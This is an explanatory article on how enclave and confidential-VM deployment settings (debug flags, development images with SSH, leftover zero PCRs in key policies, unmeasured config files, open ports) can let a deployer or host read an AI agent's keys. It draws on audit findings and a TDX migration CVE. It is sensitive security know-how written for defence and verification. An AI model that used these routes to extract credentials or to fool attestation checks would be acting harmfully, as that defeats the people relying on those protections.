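# How deployment settings can leave an enclave's secrets within the operator's reach

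## What an enclave should hide from the people who run it

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a region of a computer whose memory the processor shields from the machine's owner and from other software on it. Intel's older design, SGX, shields part of a single program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP shield a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Customers usually use enclaves to rent a cloud computer without trusting the cloud company with their data. Since 2024, developers have also put AI agents inside enclaves to keep each agent's keys and passwords from the people who wrote and launched it.

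An AI agent in this sense is a program that calls a language model in a loop and acts on the output. It may post to a social network, send cryptocurrency or call another company's service, and each requires a credential. Anyone with a wallet's private key can spend from the wallet, and anyone with an account's password, or an access token that the site issued to an app, can post from the account. If the developer keeps a copy of any of these credentials, an onlooker cannot tell the agent's acts from the developer's.

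Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, the launch post for an agent named TEE_HEE with its own X account and Ethereum wallet, treats keeping secrets from the operator as the test of whether an agent is autonomous at all. The post calls the difficulty of showing that no human is in control the "mechanical turk problem", after the chess-playing automaton with a man hidden inside. Its example is Truth Terminal, a popular AI account whose posts a human pasted in by hand. The human may have relayed every word faithfully, but followers had to trust that this was so. A promise to forget the password would not help, since nobody can check that a person has forgotten something.

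The remedy is for the agent's program to generate its credentials inside the enclave, where no person sees them. For a wallet, the program only has to create a private key and never send it out. A social media account starts with a password chosen by a human, so the program has to log in, replace the password, and close the other ways in, such as phone recovery and open sessions. This gives the program exclusive control of its accounts, but does not make it independent in general. TEE_HEE's makers still relied on an outside company, OpenRouter, to run the language model faithfully, and a dishonest model provider could steer such an agent without access to its keys.

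### The deployer and the host

Two parties could threaten those keys. The deployer writes the agent's configuration, supplies its starting secrets and launches it. The host is the machine the enclave runs on and whoever controls that machine. A hobbyist with a server at home is both, while a developer who rents a CVM from a cloud company is only the deployer. "Operator" can mean either or both, and claims about what "the operator" cannot do often leave unclear which is meant.

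Enclave hardware is meant to keep the host from reading the enclave's secrets. *SoK*, a 2024 survey of enclave designs by Li, Yang and colleagues, describes the adversary that designers usually assume as someone who controls all the software outside the enclave, can run privileged instructions, and manages memory mapping, devices and processor scheduling. Without an enclave to prevent it, the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory, according to Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI company's hosted-model service. With TDX, the processor encrypts the CVM's memory, so the host sees only ciphertext. Intel's white paper on TDX therefore excludes the host's operating system, BIOS and administrator from what a CVM must trust. The CVM must still trust the processor, a few modules of Intel's code, and a small signing program called the Quoting Enclave.

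A host keeps some powers even when everything is configured correctly. It can pause the CVM or switch it off, and designers do not try to prevent this, because whoever owns the machine can always cut the power. TEE_HEE's makers acknowledged this limit in their own agent. The host also carries the network traffic, and although encryption hides the content, the host can still drop it, delay it, or watch when and how much of it flows. Most vendors' guarantees also exclude attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing and similar side effects. The power that matters most for configuration faults is that the host supplies the CVM's start-up files, which gives it a chance to alter whatever the CVM does not check.

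The deployer has power before the enclave runs anything, because the deployer chooses the program. A deployer can write an agent that regularly emails its private key to the deployer, and a sound enclave will run that program and keep everyone else from interfering. Li and colleagues note that enclave designs leave developers to deal with flaws in the software they run inside. This is reasonable when the customer who writes the software is also the one whose secrets need protecting. But an agent's followers depend on software configured by the very person they want to rule out. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, adopt a threat model that fits the followers' position, counting developers and administrators among the possible attackers.

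Their paper describes dstack, an open-source framework, developed mainly by the company Phala, that runs Docker containers (programs packaged with the libraries they need) in CVMs. It has hosted several well-known agents, including TEE_HEE. In a correct dstack deployment, the deployer cannot log in to the running machine or read its memory. A deployer who wants different behaviour must launch a different version, which does not automatically get access to the agent's stored data. A key management service (KMS), itself inside an enclave, holds the keys that unlock this data and releases them only to a machine whose attestation satisfies a policy. Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* lists a deployer secretly changing the code after launch as a separate threat. The changed code produces a new hash that is not listed in the policy, so the KMS does not release the keys. This protection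 depends on who controls the policy, because a deployer who can approve new hashes alone can give a new version access to the data.

The deployer already knows any secrets they supplied, but the host that stores those secrets cannot read them, because dstack's client program encrypts them on the deployer's own computer and only the CVM can decrypt them. According to dstack's README, operators "can't swap code or access secrets". That is a fair description of the host's position in a correct set-up. Whether it also applies to the deployer depends on who approves updates, where the secrets came from, and what the configuration allows.

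### Attestation, step by step

An outsider cannot look inside an enclave, so they need other evidence of what is running there. An attestation is signed evidence of the software the enclave started with, and its signature traces back to the hardware or platform maker's keys. This evidence is based on measurements, which are hashes. A hash is a fixed-length number that anyone can compute from a file, but nobody can feasibly work out the file from the hash or find a second file with the same hash.

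Intel TDX stores the measurements in processor-protected registers, which software inside the CVM can add to but cannot reset. MRTD, the measurement register for the trust domain (Intel's name for a CVM), holds the hash of the first code loaded. Four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, hold the other measurements. Each part of a dstack machine measures the next part before it runs, so tampering shows up in a record made before the tampered part had control. Phala's *Attestation Fields Reference* and Zhou and colleagues give the following layout.

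| Register | What it covers in dstack | When it receives its value |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware, the first code in the CVM | At launch, from Intel's TDX module |
| RTMR0 | Virtual hardware: processors, memory, devices | While the firmware sets up the machine |
| RTMR1 | Linux kernel | When the firmware loads the kernel |
| RTMR2 | Kernel command line and the small start-up file system | During the kernel's start |
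| RTMR3 | Application events, including the compose hash | After the operating system starts, before the KMS releases keys |

In dstack, the kernel command line contains the hash of the main file system. RTMR2, which measures the command line, therefore fixes the whole operating system image, including whether it has a login shell.

RTMR3 identifies the agent itself. dstack defines an application in a manifest, a file named app-compose.json. It contains the Docker compose file, which lists the containers to start and their settings, along with switches of dstack's own: whether the logs are public, for instance, or which environment variables the CVM will accept. The operating system computes the SHA-256 hash of this manifest, the compose hash, and records it in RTMR3 as one of several events. Recording an event means mixing it into the value already there:

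`RTMR3_new = SHA384(RTMR3_old || SHA384(event))`

The two bars join one string of bytes to the next. The register starts as 48 zero bytes, and each event replaces its value with a hash of the old value and the event. Each value therefore depends on all the earlier events and their order, so a program that takes over the machine an hour after launch can append events but cannot remove the compose hash. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), a security review that Phala commissioned, lists the events in order: the application's identifier, the compose hash, the identifier of this particular instance, and a marker that the boot measurements are complete. The machine requests its keys only after these events are recorded. This order matters because a KMS can check an application only by what the register already holds.

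Software inside the CVM can read its own registers through files that Linux kernel documentation (2025) describes, but an outsider has no reason to believe unsigned values from a stranger's program. So the CVM asks the processor for a report, which contains the registers, some flags about how the CVM started, and 64 bytes that the software chooses, called the report data. As Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains, the Quoting Enclave on the same machine confirms that the report originated there and signs it with a private key whose certificates lead back to Intel. The signed report is called a quote. Neither the deployer nor the host has the signing key.

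The report data ties the quote to a particular conversation. The software usually fills this field with a public key it has just generated or a random number the verifier has just sent. Without that link, zkSecurity points out, an attacker could copy a genuine quote from an honest machine and present it with their own key.

Intel lists four checks a verifier can make on a quote: that the signature leads back to Intel, that the machine's firmware has the security patches it should, that the measurements match the expected ones, and that the report data holds the right key or number. The verifier chooses which of these to run, so "the attestation verifies" can mean very little. Checking the signature alone establishes only that some CVM on a real Intel processor produced the quote, and an enclave that sends out its private key would still pass that check.

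Amazon's Nitro Enclaves follow the same scheme with platform configuration registers (PCRs). PCR0 covers the whole enclave image, PCR1 covers the kernel and start-up code, and PCR2 covers the application.

### A valid hash of a leaky configuration

Phala's reference page shows a sample quote in which RTMR3 is 96 hexadecimal digits starting with 2c482b5b. Nobody can tell from those digits whether the machine ran a wallet, a chatbot or a web server. Li and colleagues state that the whole method assumes the verifier already knows what the enclave should contain and can compute the expected hash from it. A stranger who comes across an agent on a social network usually doesn't know what its enclave should contain.

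The stranger needs two more things from the deployer's side, the manifest and the event log, which lists the events behind RTMR3. Following the procedure in Phala's *Verify Your Application*, the stranger starts from 48 zero bytes, applies the formula to each event in turn, and compares the result with the signed register. If they match, the log is complete and contains the compose hash that the machine recorded. The stranger then hashes the manifest and compares the result with that compose hash. If the deployer withholds the manifest, the stranger can still tell whether the configuration has changed since last week, but not what it permits.

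A manifest in the zkSecurity audit shows why this matters, although the auditors included it to illustrate a point about environment variables. The manifest starts a Jupyter notebook, a web page in which a user can type and run code. The notebook runs as root on an open port, with the CVM's entire file system mounted inside it and access to the socket through which dstack applications request their keys. Anyone who can log in to the notebook can read whatever the CVM holds. The manifest also makes the logs public, and Jupyter by default prints its login token in its start-up log, so strangers may well be able to log in too.

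This manifest is sensible for experiments but would be hopeless for an agent with a wallet, even though its attestation would be flawless. The processor is genuine, the operating system is the one that dstack publishes, and the compose hash matches the manifest exactly. If the deployer turned the public logs off, the hash would change completely, but comparing the two hashes wouldn't show which configuration was safer. The attestation confirms that this configuration is running, but someone has to read it to tell whether it keeps a secret.

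Software that reports a successful check can hide this gap. Phala conceded in its *dstack Security Update* (2026) that users could misread one of its verifier's outputs as a judgement on what the events meant, when it confirmed that the event log matched the signed register. Reading the manifest also has limits. It names container images, and Zhou and colleagues stress that a quote covers only hashes of what runs. To learn whether an image matches the developer's published source code, someone has to rebuild it from that code or trust whoever built it.

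### Where a fault shows

Deployment faults leave evidence for an outsider in different places, and some may leave none. Some appear in a signed field of the quote. The main example is debug mode, a launch setting that lets the host inspect the enclave. TDX records it among the flags in the report, and Intel's attestation service passes it on as a claim named tdx_is_debuggable. A verifier can detect such a fault by checking the field, without needing anything from the deployer.

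Other faults, such as the one in the notebook manifest, lie in a measured file, and an outsider can find them only if someone publishes the file and someone reads it. Another example is a development image, which is an operating system with remote login and debugging tools left in. It changes the boot registers, but a verifier can't interpret the changed hash without the production image's values to compare it with. Anyone can obtain those values for dstack, because its operating system is open source and can be rebuilt, and a public tool computes the expected registers on an ordinary computer.

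The remaining faults involve things that no register measures. When zkSecurity examined dstack in 2025, the host passed five configuration files into each CVM at start-up. Changes to the manifest and to the file identifying the instance showed up in RTMR3, but changes to the system settings and to the application's own settings file did not. The auditors wanted those two measured as well, and Phala responded with documentation arguing that this was unnecessary. Measurement cannot address a deployer's private copy of a password, because a copy on somebody's laptop is not part of the enclave. A published manifest can still alert readers to the risk, because it lists the names of the environment variables that the CVM accepts. A reader who sees a name for a wallet key or an account password knows that the secret may have come from outside, but not its value or who else has it.

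## Debug mode in enclaves, from 2015

Intel's SGX had a debug mode when it came to market in 2015, and Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and AWS Nitro Enclaves each have their own version. A debugger pauses a program and shows the developer its variables. On an ordinary computer, it reads them through the operating system, which can read any program's memory. An enclave deliberately blocks that access, so a developer whose enclave crashed would have little information about why. Enclave makers therefore added debug mode, which lets the host see inside the enclave. Developers turn it on at launch while they test with dummy secrets, and they are supposed to leave it off once the secrets are real.

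The debug setting is easy to get wrong because the program inside the enclave usually behaves the same with debug mode on or off. An agent launched in debug mode on a TDX machine can post, trade and produce attestations as usual while the host reads its wallet key.

### What the host can see

On SGX, the host's operating system can read and write a debug enclave's memory with two processor instructions, EDBGRD and EDBGWR, which do not work on production enclaves.

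The TDX debug flag exposes a whole virtual machine. Google's engineers reviewed TDX with Intel's cooperation in 2025. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, which reports the results, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) write that the flag gives the host access to the CVM's private memory, the state of its virtual processors and its control settings. The host can also modify them, which Intel's base specification for TDX (2025) covers under "off-TD debug", meaning debugging from outside the CVM.

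AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes two firmware commands that give the host access to the encrypted memory of a guest (the CVM). To read memory, the host calls SNP_DBG_DECRYPT with the address of a 4-kilobyte block. The firmware checks the guest's policy, a set of rules fixed at launch. If the policy allows debugging, the firmware decrypts the block with the guest's memory key and gives the host the plaintext. Otherwise it returns an error, POLICY_FAILURE. By repeating the call, the host can copy the guest's memory block by block. The other command, SNP_DBG_ENCRYPT, writes to guest memory under the same condition.

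Nitro's debug mode reveals much less. A Nitro enclave is a small virtual machine split off from an ordinary rented one, called the parent instance, which the deployer normally controls. Launching the enclave with `--debug-mode` or `--attach-console` lets the parent instance read the enclave's console, which shows the text that its kernel and programs print. This does not expose the enclave's memory, so a secret leaks this way only if a program prints it, though programs under test tend to print a lot.

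### Where the switch shows

The host carries out the launch, so it can turn debugging on even if the deployer doesn't want it. On TDX, for example, the host supplies the structure that contains the new machine's attributes. The host cannot hide this choice, because each platform records it in the evidence it signs. In the table below, 0x marks a hexadecimal number, and two hexadecimal digits make one byte.

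| Platform | What debug mode opens | Where the signed evidence shows it | Value in debug mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Enclave memory | First byte of the enclave's attributes | The bit worth 0x02 is 1 |
| Intel TDX | Memory and processor state | First byte of the CVM's attributes | Anything other than 0x00 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Memory, in 4-kilobyte blocks | Guest policy, starting at byte 8 of the report | Bit 19 is 1 |
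| AWS Nitro | Console output | The PCR values | All zeroes |

Software checking for debug mode in the SGX and AMD fields must test one particular bit, because the neighbouring bits have ordinary uses. The first attributes byte of an SGX production enclave is typically 0x05, where the two 1 bits mark an initialised enclave and 64-bit mode. In debug mode, the byte is 0x07. In AMD's policy, bit 17 must always be 1 and bit 16 allows two threads to share a processor core. A policy with only those two bits set is 0x30000, and allowing debugging changes it to 0xB0000.

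TDX, by contrast, has 64 bits of attributes, and Intel reserves the first byte for a group called TD Under Debug. According to Swidowski and colleagues, setting any bit in that group to 1 makes the CVM untrusted.

AMD also lets deployers prevent a host from passing off a debug launch as theirs. The deployer can sign an identity block containing the expected measurement and policy, and the firmware refuses to finish a launch that does not match it. A dishonest host could omit this optional block, but the attestation report would then lack the hash of the key that signed it. A verifier could therefore tell that the firmware had not enforced the deployer's policy.

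### Why the signature still verifies

The Quoting Enclave signs a debug CVM's report with the same key it uses for any other report. The signature is valid, and the report correctly indicates that the host can read everything in the CVM. A verifier that checks only the signature will miss this.

The same gap exists on Nitro. Gonzalez's *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves* gives developers a worked example in C. The program checks the document's format, traces its certificate back to Amazon's root certificate, and then checks the signature over the contents. Part-way through, it prints "Root of Trust Verified!". These checks show that the PCR values came from Amazon's system, but the program never compares the values with anything, so a document whose PCRs were all zeroes would pass.

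Comparing measurements as well catches a debug enclave on Nitro but not on Intel or AMD machines. A real PCR0 is the output of a hash function. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* gives the formula:

`PCR0 = SHA384(48 zero bytes || SHA384(kernel || command line || file systems))`

A debug enclave's PCR0 is 48 bytes of zeroes, a value that no image anyone could build would produce. A verifier that expects a particular image's PCR0 will therefore reject every debug enclave, even if the verifier's author didn't know about debug mode.

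On TDX and SEV-SNP, the measurement covers what the host loads into the machine's memory at launch. The debug setting is in a separate field, so the same image has the same measurement with debugging on or off. A follower of an agent on dstack could replay the event log, match the compose hash to the manifest, rebuild the operating system and find that everything agrees, and the host could still be reading the agent's memory. The follower would have to check the attributes byte to find out that debugging was on.

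### Zero PCRs left in a key-release policy

Nitro's zeroes protect a verifier that checks for a specific image, but they can lead developers to make a mistake during testing. Suppose a key service releases an agent's wallet key only to enclaves whose PCR0 is on a list. The developer launches the enclave in debug mode to read its error messages, and the key service refuses to release the key because the enclave's PCR0 is now zero. The quickest fix is to add 96 hexadecimal zeroes to the list. When the developer later launches the production image without debug mode, they add its real PCR0 but leave the zeroes on the list.

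The leftover line admits any image launched in debug mode, because every Nitro enclave in that mode has the same zero PCRs. The deployer can write a ten-line program that requests the wallet key and prints it, launch it in debug mode, and read the key from the console. Anyone else who can reach the key service from a parent instance can do the same, unless the service also requires a login. Amazon's signature on the attestation is genuine each time. An outsider who examines the running agent can't detect the fault, because it is in the key service's list. The production enclave still gets its key, and its attestation shows the right image.

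AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, a page of the Nitro user guide, states that attestation documents from debug enclaves "can't be used for cryptographic attestation". According to AWS, debug mode sets all PCR values to zero. Developers of outside key services write their own access rules, however, so their services reject the zeroes only if the developers thought to include that check. The safest rule is to refuse an all-zero PCR0 before consulting any list of accepted values. It also helps to require the right value for PCR8, a hash of the certificate that signed the enclave image, or PCR3, a hash of the IAM role assigned to the parent instance. Either requirement would shut out a debug enclave even if the zeroes were still on the PCR0 list.

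SEV-SNP has a related problem that doesn't involve a key service. A guest can request a secret key from the AMD firmware, derived from a key in the chip, and use it to encrypt stored data between launches. The guest chooses which facts about itself go into the derivation, and both the measurement and the guest policy are optional. If an agent includes the measurement but omits the policy, and its deployer signed no identity block, the host can shut the agent down and relaunch the same image on the same chip with debugging allowed. The relaunched agent derives the same key, and the host can read it from memory. No verifier takes part in this process, so none can reject the debug copy. The agent's developer has to prevent this by including the policy in the derivation, which would give the debug copy a different key that can't decrypt the stored data.

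### The 2025 dcap-qvl finding

Phala checks Intel quotes with dcap-qvl, its own rewrite in the Rust language of Intel's C++ verification library. The library did look at the debug flag. When zkSecurity audited dstack in May and June 2025, it found that the test was narrower than Intel's rule, which requires every flag in the TD Under Debug group to be zero before anyone gives a CVM production secrets. The code tested a single bit:

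`is_debug = td_attributes[0] & 0x01 != 0`

The `&` operation keeps only the bits that are 1 in both numbers, so `& 0x01` discards everything except the lowest bit. Phala's correction removed it and tested the whole byte:

`is_debug = td_attributes[0] != 0`

Three values of the byte show the difference.

| First attributes byte | In binary | Old check | Corrected check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x00 | 00000000 | Accepts | Accepts |
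| 0x01 | 00000001 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 0x10 | 00010000 | Accepts | Rejects |

With 0x10, the old code computed 0x10 & 0x01, got zero, and treated the CVM as a production machine.

zkSecurity rated the finding medium and explained that nobody could exploit it at the time. The ordinary debug flag is the lowest bit, which the old code caught. The other seven were reserved for future use, to be given a meaning by a later microcode update, so a genuine processor had no reason to issue a quote containing 0x10. An attacker who changed the byte in an existing quote would have broken the signature, and would have gained nothing, since the change would only make the CVM look worse.

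The fix mattered because reserved bits can later be given a use. In February 2026 Swidowski and colleagues still described the debug flag as the only one defined in its group. A month later a Linux kernel patch, Patchew's *x86/tdx*, listed the TDX attributes by name, with three performance-profiling flags directly after the debug flag. If such a flag is in the first byte, a verifier with the old check accepts it. The corrected check rejects it, along with any other flag Intel might add to that byte, until someone decides that it is harmless. The single-bit test is correct for SGX, and the same function in dcap-qvl used one there, which may be how it got into the TDX code.

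A debug check is also reliable only if the signature check before it is. According to an advisory reproduced by the security company Mondoo, the dcap-qvl library had a separate and much more serious flaw. It did not properly verify the identity of the Quoting Enclave, so an attacker could impersonate that enclave and sign their own quotes with the debug byte set to 0x00. Version 0.3.9 fixed the flaw.

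### A flag that changed after the check

Even a verifier who reads the debug field correctly relies on it not changing later. AMD fixes the guest policy for the guest's lifetime, and TDX is meant to fix its attributes in the same way. Swidowski and colleagues found a way around this restriction on TDX, and Intel catalogued the flaw as CVE-2025-30513.

The flaw was in live migration, in which a cloud company moves a running CVM from one machine to another. On the receiving machine, the TDX module, the Intel software that manages CVMs, imports the CVM's settings in several encrypted pieces. It refuses any import whose debug flag is on. But the host could interrupt the import between pieces and call the function that sets up a brand-new CVM, requesting debug mode and deliberately including an invalid value in another setting. The module wrote the debug flag first, then returned an error when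 it reached the invalid value, without undoing the change to the flag. The host could then resume the import, and the module would continue with the CVM now in debug mode. This let the host obtain the key that decrypts the migration data, which includes the CVM's entire memory.

The attack worked even though the verifier did everything right, because the CVM became readable only after it had passed attestation with its debug flag off and received its secrets. The host needed only one machine, since it could start a migration from that machine to itself and never finish it.

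Intel (2026) disclosed the flaw on 10 February in an advisory rated high severity, after supplying customers with corrected modules in late 2025. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against its CVM customers. The attack works only on CVMs whose attributes permit migration, which is set by a flag in the same signed field as the debug flag. Swidowski and colleagues advised that, until every machine had the fix, customers confirm from the attestation that migration was off. The quote also includes the module's security version, so a verifier can require a corrected version.

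### What is left to the verifier

Hardware makers have largely solved the problem of detecting debug mode for anyone who does the checks. If the machine is up to date and the attestation report's signature is valid, a debug flag of zero rules out the hardware's debug access for that launch. Besides tdx_is_debuggable, Intel's attestation service reports a claim called dbgstat, for which Intel's advice is, "Never trust debuggable TEEs with secrets."

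But such a claim helps only if someone acts on it. For a secret that arrives from outside, the key service must check the claim before releasing the secret, because a follower who looks at the quote a week later can't undo a bad release. A wallet key that the agent generated for itself is harder to vouch for, because its safety depends on the launch in which the agent created it. If that launch was in debug mode and the agent carried the key over to a production enclave, the host may have kept a copy, and today's quote will show no sign of a problem. To rule this out, a follower needs a quote from the original launch, with the wallet's address or public key in its report data.

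Also, a clear debug field rules out only the access that the hardware provides. A development image with a login prompt leaves the field at zero, because the processor does not check whether the operating system inside offers one.

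## Shells and open ports in confidential virtual machines, 2022 to 2025

An SGX enclave has to treat the operating system as hostile, because the software that accepts logins, opens network ports and drives the hardware runs outside it. A CVM runs the operating system inside the enclave. This made enclaves much easier to use, since developers could run ordinary Docker containers without rewriting them. But general-purpose Linux comes with many ways for an administrator to get in, and whoever builds a CVM image has to find and remove them.

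SSH is the most familiar way to open a shell, which lets someone type commands on a remote machine. The processor decrypts a CVM's memory for code running inside it, including the shell that SSH opens. From that shell, a root user can read the memory of other programs and the files on the unlocked disk. In dstack, according to zkSecurity, the CVM saves the keys it receives from the KMS in a file named `/dstack/.appkeys.json`, which includes the key to the encrypted data disk and a private key for signing.

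The hardware debug field stays clear throughout. Debug mode gives access to the host, while SSH gives it to whoever holds the login key, usually the deployer. A company that rents a CVM can leave SSH on and still keep its data from the cloud provider, since the provider has no login key. Such a CVM offers an agent's followers very little, because the deployer can log in at any time.

### dstack's production and development images

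dstack comes in two versions, and the development image adds tools to the package list that both share. zkSecurity's audit gives the shared list by package and the development extras by category. This was the position in mid-2025:

| Component | Use | Production | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| busybox, run-postinsts, base-files, base-passwd, netbase, systemd | Basic commands and settings, starting services | Yes | Yes |
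| docker-moby, docker-compose | Running the containers | Yes | Yes |
| tdx-guest-ko, dstack-guest | Attestation, keys and set-up | Yes | Yes |
| cryptsetup, dstack-zfs | Encrypted data disk | Yes | Yes |
| wireguard-tools, iptables, kernel-module-tun | Encrypted network tunnel and firewall | Yes | Yes |
| curl, jq, chrony, chronyc | Downloads, reading settings, keeping time | Yes | Yes |
| qemu-guest-agent | Carrying out commands from the host | Yes | Yes |
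| Console login services | Login prompt on the console | No | Yes |
| SSH server | Remote login | No | Yes |
| Extra shells, editors, network and debugging tools | Troubleshooting | No | Yes |

zkSecurity's summary describes the production image as stripped of shells, but that can't be literally true, because the auditors ran a shell script of their own inside a production CVM. dstack needs a shell to start the containers. What the production image is supposed to lack is any way for a person outside to reach that shell.

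On Phala's cloud service, the deployer picks the image when creating the CVM, and the names of development images differ from the others only by the word "dev". Phala copies every SSH key saved in the deployer's account into each new CVM, so a deployer who picks a development image can log in without further setup. Phala advises against using development images in production.

The two images produce mostly the same attestation. The build gives both the same firmware, kernel and start-up file system. Only the main file system differs, which changes RTMR2. MRTD, RTMR0 and RTMR1 match when the virtual hardware is the same. The compose hash in RTMR3 also matches, because the manifest does not specify the operating system. Replaying the event log and finding the right compose hash therefore does not show whether the deployer can log in.

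The follower can settle this by comparing RTMR2 with the value computed from the production image. A KMS needs to make the same distinction. According to dstack's deployment guide, each image release includes its hash in `digest.txt`, and the KMS owner enters that hash in the authorisation settings. Adding a development image's hash during testing and forgetting to remove it is much the same mistake as leaving Nitro's zeroes in a key-release policy. The deployer could then relaunch the agent on the development image, receive the agent's keys from the KMS, and read them over SSH.

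### Google Confidential Space

Google introduced Confidential Space in 2022 for organisations that want to combine their data without showing it to one another. A workload author builds a container, a workload operator launches it in a CVM, and data collaborators decide whether to give it their data. The collaborators don't trust the operator, and an agent's followers should regard the agent's deployer in roughly the same way.

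Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* describes a production image and a debug image. The production image has no remote access, and by default the machine stops when the container finishes. The debug image runs an SSH server, gives the operator root access, and keeps the machine running afterwards so that the operator can investigate. Google Cloud's debugging guide explains that, after logging in, the operator can open a shell inside the workload's container with one more command. Operators have reason to want this access, because when a workload fails on the production image, they learn only that it returned a non-zero code.

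A flaw in an SSH server can also let in people who have no login key. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes* list a 2024 patch to the debug image for CVE-2024-6387, an OpenSSH flaw that could let an attacker run code as root without logging in.

A verifier of dstack has to recognise a development image by its hash. In Confidential Space, an attestation service interprets the measurements and issues a signed token with the result in words. This is simpler for the verifier, who must then trust the service's interpretation. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, the `dbgstat` claim is "disabled-since-boot" for production images and "enabled" for debug images. Google's claim describes the operating system image, although Intel's service uses the same name for a claim about the hardware. Two other claims in Google's token don't distinguish production from debug images,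 because `swname`, the operating system's name, is `CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE` for both and the secure boot claim is always true.

Google also gives support attributes to production images but not to debug images, so a policy that requires the STABLE attribute excludes debug images. A production image is LATEST for about a month and STABLE for about six months. In April 2027, Google will start removing the STABLE attribute from images whose six months have passed, and the same policy will then exclude outdated images too.

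In *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025) considered what could happen if a policy did not check for the debug image. They work for NCC Group, a security company that Google hired to review the system running on TDX with the data stored at Amazon. If the Amazon access policy requires only a valid token and the right container, the operator can launch that container on the debug image. The token is genuine and the container's hash matches, so Amazon grants access to the data. The operator can then log in over SSH and copy the token out.

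The reviewers found no major vulnerabilities in the design of Confidential Space. They presented this as a possible attack on a badly written policy, not one they had seen happen. But they wrote that "No existing control mitigates this threat", since the protection depends on each customer adding the check. They recommended that access policies require STABLE. Google's list of claims it passes to Amazon as tags includes the support attributes but not `dbgstat`, so a policy that relies on those tags has to use the support attributes.

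Even on the production image, the operator controls some launch settings. The author limits that control with launch policies, which are labels in the container image. According to Google Cloud's *Launch policies*, the operator may set only the environment variables the author has listed by name. The operator may also ask to send the container's output to Google's logging service or to the serial console. The default policy, `debugonly`, permits this only on the debug image, and the author can change it to `always` or `never`. By default, the operator can't replace the container's start command or give it extra Linux privileges.

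These labels are part of the container image, so the image's digest, a hash that identifies it, covers them. A data collaborator who has read the labels and requires that digest knows that the operator can't loosen the policies. The token also lists the environment variables passed to the container, with their values. This reveals any changes the operator has made to them, but it also exposes any password stored in them.

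### What the 2025 audit found in dstack's production image

A production image can also contain an unused way in. zkSecurity found two in dstack's and rated both medium severity.

One was agetty, the program that displays a login prompt on a Linux console. A CVM's serial console connects to the host, so the host can try to log in at any prompt shown there. For production images, dstack's build deleted the service files that start the prompt but left agetty itself and systemd-getty-generator, which automatically creates such services for any console it detects. If the login service had started, the host might have obtained a root shell without changing any measurement.

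The auditors checked a production CVM and found that both programs were present but the login service was not running. They knew of no way for the host to start it using only the controls of QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machine. An attacker would have needed another vulnerability first. Phala responded by hardening the image further.

The other was qemu-guest-agent, which on an ordinary cloud machine lets the provider do maintenance from the host, such as reading and writing files or running commands inside the guest. It was in the package list that both dstack images shared. It did not run by default, but a rule in the operating system would start it as soon as a virtual serial device with a particular name appeared. The host supplies the virtual devices, so a malicious host could attach that device and take over the CVM.

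The host could easily add the device to QEMU's launch command, but this would change the measurements, and a careful verifier would reject the CVM. Adding the device after launch would avoid that problem, but the auditors found that this failed because dstack's virtual hardware had no free slot that accepts new devices while the machine is running. They called this barrier brittle, since someone could remove it by adding such a slot later for an unrelated reason. Phala removed qemu-guest-agent from the shared package list in the same set of changes as the agetty fix, and released the fixes in version 0.5.3 of the image.

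Neither program would have caused a mismatch in an attestation, because anyone who rebuilt the old production image from source would have included both programs and got the expected hash. The hash does identify the version, so a follower can at least reject images older than 0.5.3.

Other cloud providers have similar software. Azure's standard Linux images include the Azure Linux Agent, which sets up new machines and handles extensions, add-ons that let an administrator install software or run scripts. Microsoft's *Harden a Linux image to remove Azure guest agent* explains how to remove it and warns customers to understand first which functions they will lose.

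### Network cards that WhatsApp's CVMs did not need

Linux normally sets up whatever hardware it finds, which is risky when an attacker supplies the hardware. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) reported this problem in a service that summarises WhatsApp messages. Meta runs the service in CVMs on AMD processors so that its staff can't read the messages, and it hired NCC Group to test that protection.

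The reviewers found that the CVM initialised any network card that the host's virtual machine software offered it, although the service did not need one. The card received no IP address, but programs could still use it to send data to the host in raw network frames, which do not need one. In the reviewers' listing, the card had already sent 67,536 packets and received none.

The host could have used the card to pull messages out of memory only if a malicious or compromised program inside the CVM sent them. The host could also have used the card to attack the CVM's network driver with malformed data. Bakos Lang and colleagues rated the impact medium and the ease of exploitation low. Meta added rules that stop the operating system from creating these network devices, and the reviewers confirmed the fix in April 2025. They had also recommended making sure the host could not add other unexpected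 devices, such as USB devices.

### Published ports and mounted sockets

In dstack, the deployer also writes the manifest, and a few lines in it can restore access that the production image removes. The manifest can include a pre-launch script, which dstack runs as root before it starts the application's containers. NEAR AI, which runs AI services on dstack, uses such a script in its *OpenSSH Server Installer for dstack*. The script starts a container with full privileges, which installs an SSH server on the CVM itself. The tool is a counterexample to Phala's *Debug Your Application*, which assured readers that, with a non-development image, "no one will have the ability to access your CVM".

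The compose hash covers the script, so anyone who reads the manifest can find the script, but they may not be able to tell who can log in. The installer can fetch the accepted keys from a GitHub account, in which case the manifest contains the account's name but not the keys.

More often, people get in through a network port. A `ports` line in the compose file publishes a container's port, opening it on the CVM. dstack's gateway forwards internet traffic to CVMs and gives each port an address made up of the application's identifier and the port number. Searching only for `ports` lines can miss some open ports. NEAR AI's SSH server, for example, shares the CVM's own network, so people can reach it through the gateway without a `ports` line.

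An open port is harmless if the program behind it does only what its developer would let any stranger do. An agent may need one to receive chat messages or provide its attestation. But an admin interface, such as a web terminal, runs whatever commands its user types. Phala's debugging example opens such a terminal on port 7681, with a root password written in the compose file. Publishing the manifest so that followers can verify the agent also reveals the password.

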